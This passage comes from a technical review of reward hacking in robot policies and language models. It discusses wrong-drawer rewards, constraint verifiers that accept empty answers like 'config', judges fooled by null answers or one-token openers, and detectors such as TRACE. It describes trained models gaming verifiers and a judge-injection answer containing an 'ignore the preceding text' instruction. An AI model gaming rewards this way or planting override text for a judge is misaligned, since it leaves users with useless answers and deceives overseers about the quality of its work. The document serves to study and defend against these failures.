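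The policy never received the instruction. Its inputs were camera images and the robot's own position, so the instruction could influence it only through Robometer's scores. The failure therefore arose because the reward model's scores did not properly reflect the instruction, and it is not evidence that the robot learned to ignore what it was told.

Luo and colleagues examined that directly by scoring 3,584 recorded attempts again with different instructions:

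| Instruction given to Robometer | Average score when the robot opened the middle drawer | Average score when it opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "Open the bottom drawer" | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another. Opening the middle drawer scored well whichever drawer the instruction named, which makes it a generic subroutine under this reward. Suppose a policy did receive instructions, and people requested the middle and top drawers equally often. By these averages, the policy would earn about 0.64 per attempt by obeying and about 0.71 by always opening the middle drawer. Nobody has trained such a policy to test this.

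RoboReward-8B made the same error. Given the instruction to open the top drawer, it scored attempts that opened the middle drawer 4.91 out of 5 and attempts that opened the top drawer 4.83. Luo and colleagues note that the Robometer team had already found RoboReward giving high scores to robots that handled the wrong object, and had shown that these false positives reinforced the mistake in training. The human judges who approved of a gripper that was only in front of its object made a comparable error, but they were wrong about whether a grasp had happened, not about which object the instruction named.

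### Why success and failure rise together

Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-object failures, so it may seem odd that training on it increased both. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that limits how far a policy moves from its starting point. Such training maximises

E[r(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where τ is an attempt, r(τ) is its reward, π₀ is the starting policy and π is the new one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy's attempts differ from the old one's. A large β keeps the new policy close to the old one. The best policy follows in three steps:

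1. Define a candidate, π*(τ) = π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solve this for the reward, which gives r(τ) = β log(π*(τ) / π₀(τ)) + β log Z, and substitute it into the objective. The objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).
3. The first term is fixed and the divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

The best policy therefore multiplies the probability of each attempt the robot already makes by a weight, e^(r/β), and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. An outcome becomes more common if its weight is above the average weight. When β is large, that happens if its average reward is above the overall average, even if success earns a higher reward.

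The table shows the effect using Robometer's average scores for the starting policy. It uses β = 0.5 as an example and assumes that all attempts with the same outcome have the same score. The score for other failures is calculated from the overall average of 0.32.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Weight, e^(r/0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
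| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

Both high-scoring outcomes became more common, while failures in which the robot achieved little became less common. Individual attempts changed in the same way in a related experiment with a different starting policy, where Luo and colleagues compared 2,560 pairs of attempts before and after Robometer training. Of the attempts that had failed without opening the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

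The formula is only approximate here, because training the whole network can also produce movements that the starting policy never made. Reweighting the starting policy's real attempts predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points under Robometer, and the measured rise averaged 10.2 points over eight runs. Under the ground-truth reward, it predicted a fall of 2.5 points, but measured failures rose by 1.9 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

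Stronger optimisation can also reduce success, because then only the highest scores matter. In a simpler set-up, the researchers left the network unchanged and trained only the choice among 24 fixed random starting points for its movements. In one run of 64 test attempts, Robometer training reduced successes from 12 to 4 and raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54. The same run with the ground-truth reward ended with 54 successes. Across two tasks and two visual rewards, 11 of 20 training runs of this kind produced significantly more wrong-object failures.

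### How a good average concealed the fault

Developers often check a reward model by measuring how well it separates successes from failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, which looks good.

This figure is a weighted average over two kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 did not. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 for successes against wrong-drawer failures and 0.914 for successes against the rest:

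(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.092 + 0.759 = 0.850.

Wrong-drawer failures make up only 17% of all failures, so Robometer's near-chance performance on them barely lowers its average. Even a model that scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success would average 0.759. As training makes these failures more common, the original average becomes less relevant to the final policy.

Luo and colleagues recommend scoring the starting policy's attempts by type of outcome before any training. This took 120 to 512 attempts in their experiments, compared with 5,040 for a training run. A person can label the attempts from video if no simulator is available. If wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common.

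### Predictions made before training

The researchers tested this rule on a second task, where a robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while ignoring a second cube. The starting policy chose between the cubes largely by position, so stacking the wrong cube took the place of stacking the right one, and the rule therefore compares the scores of these two outcomes. When the cubes were nearly the same colour, Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the lower position, even if it was the wrong cube.

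| Position of the requested cube | Other cube | Prediction for wrong-cube stacks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Nearly the same red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Lower | Nearly the same red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Upper | Nearly the same red or blue, mixed in training | No increase | 18% | 0% |

Training on the ground-truth reward in the first arrangement eliminated wrong-cube stacks. In the second arrangement, which only swaps the cubes, training with Robometer raised success to 88%. Training with the same reward model can therefore produce right or wrong behaviour depending on where the objects are, so a developer who tested only the second arrangement would have missed the problem.

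Luo and colleagues trained the whole network in nine experiments, including these three. The check was right in all nine, and they made seven of the predictions beforehand. Its success depended on knowing which outcomes compete. In the second arrangement, wrong-cube stacks scored about 0.52 before training, well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts. If the researchers had used the comparison from the drawer task, they would have wrongly predicted an increase. They avoided this by studying how the starting policy chose a cube, which may be harder in a kitchen with dozens of objects.

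### Results on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues then ran the drawer policies on a real robot arm without training them further. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on re-rendered Robometer scores | 18.3% | 10.8% |

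Robometer training nearly tripled the rate of wrong-object failures. The 14.2-point gap between Robometer and the ground truth is uncertain and could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 points, but all three Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any policy trained on the ground truth. The three trained policies' success rates are too close to rank.

### Repairing the reward

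For the last row of the table, the researchers changed the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction did not name back where it had started, then rendered the eight frames again for Robometer to score. Attempts that opened only the upper drawer now looked as if the robot had opened nothing. Their average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes still averaged 0.61.

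In simulation, training on these scores raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, nearly the same changes as training on the ground truth produced. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had done the most damage, success rose from 19% to 82%, and the robot never stacked the wrong cube. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not help, which confirms that moving them back caused the improvement.

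Two simpler changes to the reward failed. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved reduced successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512, because nearly all successful attempts nudged another drawer slightly. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" ranked wrong-object failures above successes. In the experiment with the other starting policy, a separate classifier trained on labelled attempts prevented the increase. It worked equally well without Robometer, so most of the useful information came from the labels.

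Re-rendering needs no labels, but it needs a simulator and someone or something to identify which objects the instruction names. This identification supplies the connection between word and object that Robometer lacked. Identifying the objects is easy for "the middle drawer" and harder for "make room on the table". Re-rendering also hides side effects. A robot that opened both drawers would earn the full reward, because the frames would show the upper one as untouched.

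### Pushing instead of grasping

Reward training can also make a robot handle the correct object in an unexpected way. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations and then on a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing. In one simulated task, the robot had to move a can to a place beside a pot. In every demonstration, it picked up the can, carried it over and set it down, but after reward training it pushed the can into place. The same thing happened in tasks that required putting one object to the left or right of another.

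Li and colleagues present this as a useful discovery, which they call "pushcut". Success on the can task rose from 28.1% to 61.2% after reward training, and demonstrations alone could not have taught the robot to push. They describe pushing as more efficient and say that reward training gradually eliminates less efficient behaviour. But they reward only success, and *PolicyTrim* (2026) points out that such a reward cannot distinguish a short completion from a long one. Pushing more likely spread because it succeeded more often, perhaps after the starting policy had pushed a few cans by accident while trying to grasp them.

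The behaviour can also depart from the instruction. Pushing the can satisfies a request to move it next to the pot, but if someone asks the robot to pick up the can and place it there, pushing skips part of the request and still earns the full reward. Even the simpler request may carry unstated conditions, such as not spilling an open can. Like the goal reward in the navigation experiment, this reward depends on where things end up, not on how they got there. A designer who cares about the method has to include it in the success test.

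Pushing is not evidence that the robot ignores its instructions, since it still has to bring the correct object to the correct place. Li and colleagues also trained on these tasks separately, so the instruction could not have helped the robot choose between them.

In their experiments, reward training also failed on five such tasks when the model had seen no demonstrations of them. The model never succeeded, so it never earned a reward to learn from. With 100 demonstrations per task, reward training raised average success from 7.3% to 25.4%, and with 1,000, from 28.2% to 50.4%.

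Another of their experiments counts against the idea that reward training generally weakens instruction-following. They trained on nine of the ten tasks in a LIBERO set and tested on the tenth. The Goal set, whose tasks all share one scene, is the most informative. Further imitation of the nine tasks reduced success on the withheld task to zero almost immediately in all three cases they tried, while reward training on the same nine tasks improved it by 5 to 15 points. The starting model had apparently learned from one demonstration of every task, so it already had some knowledge of what the tenth instruction meant. Further imitation destroyed that knowledge, but reward training preserved it even though the tenth task was never rewarded.

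## Language models rewarded by automatic checkers and judges

To train a language model on reward, developers must give each of its answers a numerical score. People cannot read millions of answers, so a program or another model usually does the scoring. A pattern of words that scores well whatever the user asked is a generic subroutine.

### How an answer becomes a reward

A *verifier* is a program that checks an answer against a fixed criterion. It might count the words, compare the final number with the known solution or run tests on code, and it usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A *judge* is a language model that reads an answer, usually with the request and sometimes with a correct reference answer, and returns a verdict or a score. During training, the model being trained writes several answers to the same prompt, and their scores serve as rewards.

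*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes all automatic checkers and judges as forms of compression, because each gives the same score to many different answers. A valid proof and an invented argument that reaches the same result can both receive a score of 1, and the invented argument is often easier to produce.

### The request and the constraint

Many prompts combine a *request*, which is what the user wants to know or have done, with a *constraint*, which is a condition on the answer, such as a word limit. Programs can check constraints much more easily than requests, so IFBench, a widely used test of instruction-following, adds constraints to ordinary requests and checks only the constraints.

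Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, had three language models judge how well each answer dealt with the request, from 1 to 10. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation when it received the request alone, and the judges rated it 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model's whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The verifier passed this answer, but the judges rated it 2.00.

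The same string would pass with any request that carried this constraint, because IFBench scores only whether the response meets the constraint. A model can therefore ignore the request without losing points.

Constraints can make a good answer harder to write, so some loss of quality is expected, but a good explanation can still include five numbers. The leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested all answered the requests well without constraints. When constraints were added, the models that met the most of them also tended to answer the requests worst. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis ranks models on instruction-following using only the constraint scores.

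### Training on the verifier

Yoon and colleagues tested whether this scoring causes bad answers when used as a reward. They trained three small models, two of them both with and without written reasoning, for five settings in all. Each of the 95,373 training prompts had one to five constraints, and the reward was the share of constraints met. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

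One prompt asked for a list defining preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the four names and defined none of them. Another prompt asked what a piece of code does and required that the answer repeat no word more than five times. The trained model replied "config", and a one-word answer meets that constraint whatever the request.

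Before training, the model had met the same constraint with a good explanation of the code, which the judge rated 7. The empty answer earned no more reward than that explanation, so the verifier did not favor the change on this prompt. Such changes were still common. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points where the model met the constraints both before and after training, compared with 2.05 points where it had failed before. The model probably learned to answer this way on harder prompts and then did the same on easier ones. Quality and length fell most under constraints on individual words, which were hardest for the untrained models and which a short answer is less likely to break.

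Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in published models. They compared three OLMo 3 models before and after training with verifiers, and each met more constraints afterwards but gave worse answers. That training also included other kinds of task, so the five controlled comparisons are better evidence of the cause.

### What the verifier leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify the missing part of the reward. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y an answer.

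1. The goal is an answer with a high probability given both parts of the prompt, p(y | x, c).
2. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x).
3. The denominator does not depend on the answer, so it cannot affect which answer is best.
4. Taking logarithms, the best answer maximises log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x).

The first term measures whether the answer meets the constraint, which is what the verifier checks. The second measures how probable the answer would be if the user had made the same request without the constraint. When a constraint can only be met or not met, the first term is zero for every answer that meets it and minus infinity for every other answer. The ranking of acceptable answers then depends only on the second term, which the verifier's reward omits.

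Training usually includes a substitute for this term, the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. In these experiments its weight was only 0.001. Raising the weight to 0.05 completely restored the smallest model's answer quality, but mainly by preventing the model from learning, since constraint satisfaction then rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%.

The missing term can be estimated with the model as it was before training. Yoon and colleagues gave this model only the request and calculated ℓ, the average log-probability it assigned to an answer's tokens. For the smallest model, verifier training lowered ℓ from −1.50 to −5.91. This means a typical token's probability fell from about 22% to 0.3%, so the new answers looked very unlike replies to the request.

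An attempt to fix this by rewarding a high ℓ directly created another generic subroutine. The model learned to repeat phrases, since repeated text is easy to predict. Its answers grew from an average of 485 tokens to 1,677, and their quality fell to 1.91, lower than under the verifier alone. The usefulness of the term in Bayes' rule is limited by the model that estimates it, because an answer that model finds probable is not necessarily good.

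### A reward with two bounds

The method that Yoon and colleagues propose, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards answers whose ℓ is neither too low nor too high. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraint and once without it. Scoring both answers against the request alone gives a lower bound ℓ₀ from the constrained answer and an upper bound ℓ₁ from the unconstrained one. The reward for a new answer is then:

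- the verifier's score, if ℓ is below ℓ₀;
- the verifier's score plus a bonus of 0.1, if ℓ is between the bounds and the answer meets at least one constraint;
- zero, if ℓ is above ℓ₁.

Suppose there is one constraint and the bounds are −1.8 and −1.0. A bare list that meets the constraint, with an ℓ of −5, gets a reward of 1. A full answer that meets it, with an ℓ of −1.4, gets 1.1. A phrase repeated over and over, with an ℓ of −0.5, gets 0 even if it meets the constraint.

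The bonus works as a tie-breaker. With at most five constraints, each one is worth at least 0.2, so a model never gains by breaking a constraint to get the bonus. But among answers that meet the same constraints, those that resemble a normal reply to the request now score higher.

The table gives results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, including versions of CALIF with one bound removed.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Answer quality | Average ℓ | Length in tokens |
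|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier plus direct reward for ℓ | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, the model returned to very short answers, and without the upper bound, it drifted towards long, predictable ones. Averaged over all five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and raised quality slightly, to 4.59.

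CALIF therefore keeps less than half of the 18-point gain that the verifier alone produced. Part of the verifier's gain came from answers like "config", but the averages do not show how much. CALIF did clearly better on three broader benchmarks, which also assess content. It improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while verifier training did so in 14.

CALIF also assumes that the starting model already answers requests well. If it does not, the bounds mark out a region of mediocre answers, and the bonus encourages the model to stay there, with little incentive to improve.

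### How far to trust the quality ratings

Language models, not people, assigned these quality scores. Three judges rated the leading models, but the training results rely mainly on one, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its criteria include depth and creativity, so a short answer may lose points even when the constraint calls for brevity. CALIF's answers beat those from verifier training 78% of the time, counting ties as half, but the same judge chose the winners, so this result adds little independent support.

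The decline in quality is still hard to dismiss, because "config" clearly does not explain a function, and ℓ, which involves no judge, also fell. The small differences are less certain. Scores from one judge are not enough to establish whether CALIF really improved quality from 4.51 to 4.59.

Yoon and colleagues also tried basing the bonus on a judge's rating. The resulting models usually scored higher on answer quality than CALIF's, which is unsurprising because the training and test judges used the same written criteria. CALIF beat both kinds of judge reward on 10 of the 11 measures for one model and on 7 for another.

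### Answers that judges accept whatever the question

Early judges could fail to catch an answer that ignored the request, even though they were shown the request. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a "null model", which gives the same answer to every question, in AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compared a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. The null model won 86.5% of the comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length. The best verified result from a real model was 57.5%.

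The fixed answer worked by imitating the format of the judge's input. It contained an instruction to ignore the preceding text, followed by a false instruction to output nothing and two empty answers. Because the two answers now looked identical, the judge defaulted to its bias toward whichever came first. Fixed answers that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons, so the judge did take relevance into account but failed here to identify which text was the question.

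Zheng and colleagues tested two defences. The first was to keep the real form secret and publish only reworded versions, but with Llama 3 as the judge, an answer developed on those versions still had a 92.1% win rate on the original. The second, a filter for unnatural text, missed a simpler version of the answer that had a 76.8% win rate. Because people designed the answer deliberately and refined it with an automated search, the result shows that a benchmark could be fooled, but not that a model would discover the trick in training.

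*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned a much simpler trick while being trained to solve problems. Qwen2.5-72B judged each answer by comparing it with a correct reference answer. The model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which the judge kept marking correct.

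The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten such replies, including a colon and a single space, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge wrongly accepted these replies.

| Judge | Average (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
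| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after ordinary training as a judge | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training with empty openings added | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Newer models have replaced all of these judges, so the rates are only of historical interest, but the remedy is still relevant. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples for training a judge. The resulting judge rejected nearly all the empty replies and agreed with people about as closely as GPT-4o did. The last two rows suggest that ordinary judge training had already removed most of the problem on average, and that the added fragments helped mainly in the worst cases.

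Withholding the question from the judge also helped. On a set of school arithmetic problems, it reduced Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero, since the judge then only had to compare an answer with the reference. On open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking judges to reason first and taking a majority vote did not reliably help, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average false acceptance rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

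Ten fixed replies cannot represent everything a model might try during training. A search for phrases similar to "Thought process:" turned up "mental process", which GPT-4o accepted for 16.1% of the arithmetic problems.

### An agent that does nothing

Scorers for agents that carry out tasks often check the final result. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The agent should look up the rules and decline. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent returning only empty responses also passed these tasks. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

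The do-nothing agent is an untrained blind baseline, like the navigation agents without directions, so it is not a case of learned specification gaming. It shows that an agent can score 38% on this test without reading anything. An agent trained on the same checks could earn that share of the reward by doing nothing.

Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found that in seven, a passing result did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. In coding benchmarks, for instance, a faulty repair can pass when the tests miss the fault. In their checklist, they ask designers to rule out success by guessing or by trivial changes, and to check for unwanted effects as well as the requested one. For τ-bench's impossible tasks, a scorer would also need to check that the agent told the customer why it could not help.

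### Answering without looking at the picture

A model that receives an image and a question can ignore the image. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. Their simplest reward scored the form of the reply and favoured refusals. A separate judge assessed whether each reply served the real purpose or exploited the reward.

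The judge classed 42.6% of the smallest model's replies as exploiting the simplest reward, and many of these were refusals of harmless questions. Giving credit for keywords from a reference answer reduced the share to 25.5%. For a model 16 times as large, the shares were 18.3% and 11.9%.

The researchers then added a reward for mentioning visual evidence, again checked by keywords. Exploitation rose slightly at all four model sizes, for example from 25.5% to 27.7% for the smallest. A model can name a plausible object without having found it in the image, so it could earn the extra reward by adding another phrase. On questions about charts, where a second model compared the evidence with the image, the same kind of reward lowered exploitation from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that whether such a reward helps depends on how reliable the check is. That is plausible, but their comparison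 changes both the task and the checker, and the differences are small.

In a more extreme test, one exact refusal phrase earned 5 points and every other reply lost 1. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to give that phrase every time, regardless of the image or question. The test is useful for comparing how quickly learning algorithms find such a policy, but it provides little evidence about whether ordinary rewards would produce one.

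A single judge, from the same model family as the trained models, again made the classifications. They are stronger evidence that replies became worse than that the models had stopped using the images. Blanking the images, as researchers did with navigation agents, would directly test whether the models still used them.

### Use and understanding

The reward can fail in the same way for language models as for robots and game agents. Robometer, the visual reward model, scored the wrong drawer almost as highly as the right one. A verifier that checks only for five numbers likewise fails to distinguish what the user asked for from other outputs.

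The parallel is weaker here because robots and text models can ignore instructions for different reasons. A robot in front of one drawer can infer the request from the scene, whereas a text model usually has only the prompt to show what the user wants. In the terms of the earlier theory, uncertainty about the request is high, but reading it has little value because the scorer never checks whether the model did. More varied requests would force a robot to attend to its instructions, but they don't help with a text model if the scorer accepts "config" for all of them.

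The agents also differ in what they know. A robot that opens the wrong drawer may never have connected the word to the object. DeepSeek V4 Pro clearly understood the request that it answered with five numbers, because it had answered the same request well without the constraint. Language models can usually understand what they are asked, so they more often fail because they don't use that understanding than because they lack it. The small models in ALFWorld were an intermediate case, because they could match "novel" to "book" when asked but often did not act on the match during the game.

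This makes one test easier to run on language models than on robots. An evaluator can keep the constraint, change the request and see whether the answer changes, without having to consider whether the model can physically do the new task.

### Traps, new names and interrupted reasoning

Researchers have built several tests that check for these patterns without relying on the score. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses trap instructions that a model can appear to satisfy with a known shortcut. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, like <<title>>. A program that checks only for the brackets will accept a copy of the example, but the trap flags it as a shortcut. Other traps check for dummy lists, pointless repetition such as "p p p", and copied section markers.

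The measure is the share of traps in which the model falls into at least one listed pattern. This share was 14.53% after training without the added judge and 7.60% after training with it, when the judge had to agree that the answer fulfilled the user's intention. Guo and colleagues keep the traps out of the reward because a model trained on them could learn to avoid the listed patterns without answering any better. The method finds only shortcuts that someone has already thought of, so it would miss the answer "config", which fits none of the four patterns.

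In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a general rule that explained the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple verifier checked whether the proposed rule gave the right direction for every train. Some models passed by listing the eastbound trains by name, which works for any set of trains and requires no general rule.

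To expose answers that list names instead of stating a rule, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars, left everything else unchanged, and checked the same answers again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. The table covers the 250 hardest tasks.

| Model | Found a rule (%) | Passed only with the old names (%) | Total the simple verifier would accept (%) |
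|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0.4 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44 | 24 | 68 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3 | 74 | 77 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The simple verifier would have ranked GPT-5 nano, the weakest GPT-5 model, first. GPT-5 nano used the shortcut more often as the tasks got harder, from none of the tasks in the easiest of four tiers to 15%, 59% and 74% in the other three. It may have understood that it should find a rule but been unable to find one, and a reward for lists would hide such a failure of ability.

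Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in any model trained without verifiers and attribute the behaviour to verifier training. Their comparison between models is suggestive at best, because it partly presumes how OpenAI trained its models and because two OLMo 3 models trained with verifiers used no shortcuts either. Their controlled experiment is more persuasive. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the verifier. The model trained with the simple verifier began to exploit it after about 250 steps, and by step 500 its reward was about 3.5 points out of 10 higher than real rules would have earned. The model trained with the verifier that renamed the trains showed no such gap. The experiment shows that the reward caused the shortcuts in this kind of puzzle, but it tested no other kind.

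Renaming works only when an evaluator knows a change that a proper answer should survive. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, instead use the fact that a shortcut is usually quicker than the task. Their method, TRACE, applies to models that write out their reasoning before answering:

1. Cut the reasoning off at several points, for example after each tenth.
2. Make the model answer immediately from what remains.
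3. Calculate the average reward at each point.
4. Measure the area under the resulting curve.

The area is small when a model needs its reasoning, because the reward stays low until near the end of that reasoning. The area is large when the model already has a way to earn the reward, because an early answer scores nearly as well as a late one. TRACE flags an answer when its area exceeds the average for the model before training.

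Wang and colleagues tested this with loopholes they planted. In one, the verifier accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem. The trained model wrote ordinary-looking reasoning and then used a generic subroutine, putting a minus sign in front of the result. In another, the problem's identification number was the correct answer. A monitoring model that read the reasoning often missed such cases because the reasoning looked sound. The methods were compared by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. For one model trained on leaked mathematics answers, TRACE scored near 1.0 and the monitor about 0.7. On programming problems with leaked solutions, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1.

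A model that isn't exploiting a loophole can also earn the reward early if the problem is easy or the answer is easy to guess, so TRACE suits tasks that require reasoning. It is less sensitive if the model was already exploiting the loophole before training, because that raises the threshold. Like the traps, it is probably safer as a test than as a reward. Wang and colleagues expect that a model penalised for early success would learn to delay its shortcut until the end of its reasoning.

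## Trials of methods meant to restore instruction-following

Re-rendering Robometer's video frames and adding CALIF's bonus both repaired a faulty reward. A robot that learns from demonstrations has no reward to repair, so researchers have changed its demonstrations, its training objective or the way the trained policy computes its movements. Tuli and colleagues found that GATA, an existing text-game agent, made little use of its recipes, then built a version that receives its instructions in a different form.

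### Several tasks for each scene

When a scene nearly determines the request, the actions in the training data can carry little information about the words. The obvious remedy is to record several tasks in every scene, as Lian and colleagues recommend for future collections. Recording is expensive, so Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generated the missing alternatives from existing recordings of wheeled robots:

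1. A program splits each recorded drive into short pieces, such as "turn left" or "go forward", according to how the robot turned.
2. At each boundary, the image-and-text model Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes something else the robot could have done there, such as "turn right at the orange table", and the matching simple command, "turn right".
3. A small policy that follows only simple commands produces that movement.
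4. The new instruction and movement join the training set beside the original ones, which start from the same image.

Their justification is a lower bound on the same mutual information that Lian and colleagues bounded from above. With o for the camera image and c for the simple command,

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o).

If four commands are equally common for an image, the first term is 2 bits. If each instruction goes with only one command, the second term is zero. The movements then carry at least 2 bits of information about the instruction, so a policy that ignores the instruction cannot predict the movements well. Labels can satisfy this bound and still be wrong. Eleven people who judged a sample found about 70% of the invented alternatives correct.

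Glossop and colleagues trained two otherwise identical policies, one with the alternatives and one without, and gave them 27 instructions in a hallway, a kitchen and a park. The policy trained with the alternatives succeeded in 68 of 135 trials and the other in 23. They write that the second policy largely ignored language. But it succeeded in all ten trials of two opposite instructions, to go left and to go right of a pillar. Unless the starting positions differed, it must have used those instructions.

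In tests on a robot arm, the two policies did about equally well when the table held no distracting objects. With distractors, the policy trained with the alternatives succeeded in 32 of 60 trials in total across the six tasks, and the policy trained without them succeeded in 19. The policy trained without them put a mushroom on a plate in 8 of 10 trials but never put it in a pot or on a cloth, so the plate may have been its default. The alternatives also made the training set larger, which could account for part of the gain.

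More variety helps only if it breaks the link between the scene and the request. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of recordings from many separate projects. Scenes from different projects hardly overlap, so a scene's appearance reveals its project and therefore which tasks are likely. Three policies trained on this collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, but all three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from another project.

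For two sets of recordings with nothing in common, Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly an irrelevant feature, such as the camera position, is linked to the task:

link = 4 / (4 + C),

where C is the total entropy of camera positions and tasks within the two sets. If each set has one position and one task, C is zero and the link is 1. If each has four positions and four tasks in every combination, C is 8 bits and the link falls to 1/3. But the camera position still reveals which set a recording belongs to, and that clue is worth 1 bit in both cases. The link falls only because the formula divides by the total variety. Removing the clue requires overlap between the sets.

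An experiment on a real robot supports this. Xing and colleagues trained π0 on one object seen from one camera position and a second object seen from another. When they swapped the positions, the robot succeeded in 20% of attempts and often moved toward the object that had been paired with that camera position in training. After they added demonstrations of a third object from both positions, success on the swapped combinations rose to 75% and the robot stopped moving toward the wrong object. Using computer-generated images from the other position raised success from 20% to 55%.

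In simulation, the researchers increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. The added variety did harm because every position now identified a task, and a small robot model's success on new combinations of task and position fell to zero.

### LangForce: a training objective that favours informative actions

Lian and colleagues designed LangForce to get more from existing recordings. The quantity they want to raise is a log-likelihood ratio:

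log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v),

where v is the camera image. It is large when an action is much more probable with the instruction than without it. Suppose a robot faces two drawers, and the image alone gives each handle a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives the requested handle 0.9 scores log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.85 bits, and a policy that ignores the words scores zero. In front of a single drawer, every competent policy scores zero, so the objective cannot create information that the recordings lack.

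To estimate both probabilities, the researchers put 64 trainable tokens between the image-and-text model and the part that generates movements. Each token can take in information only from tokens that come before it, which makes two branches possible:

- In the *prior branch*, the order is image, trainable tokens, instruction. The trainable tokens summarise the image alone.
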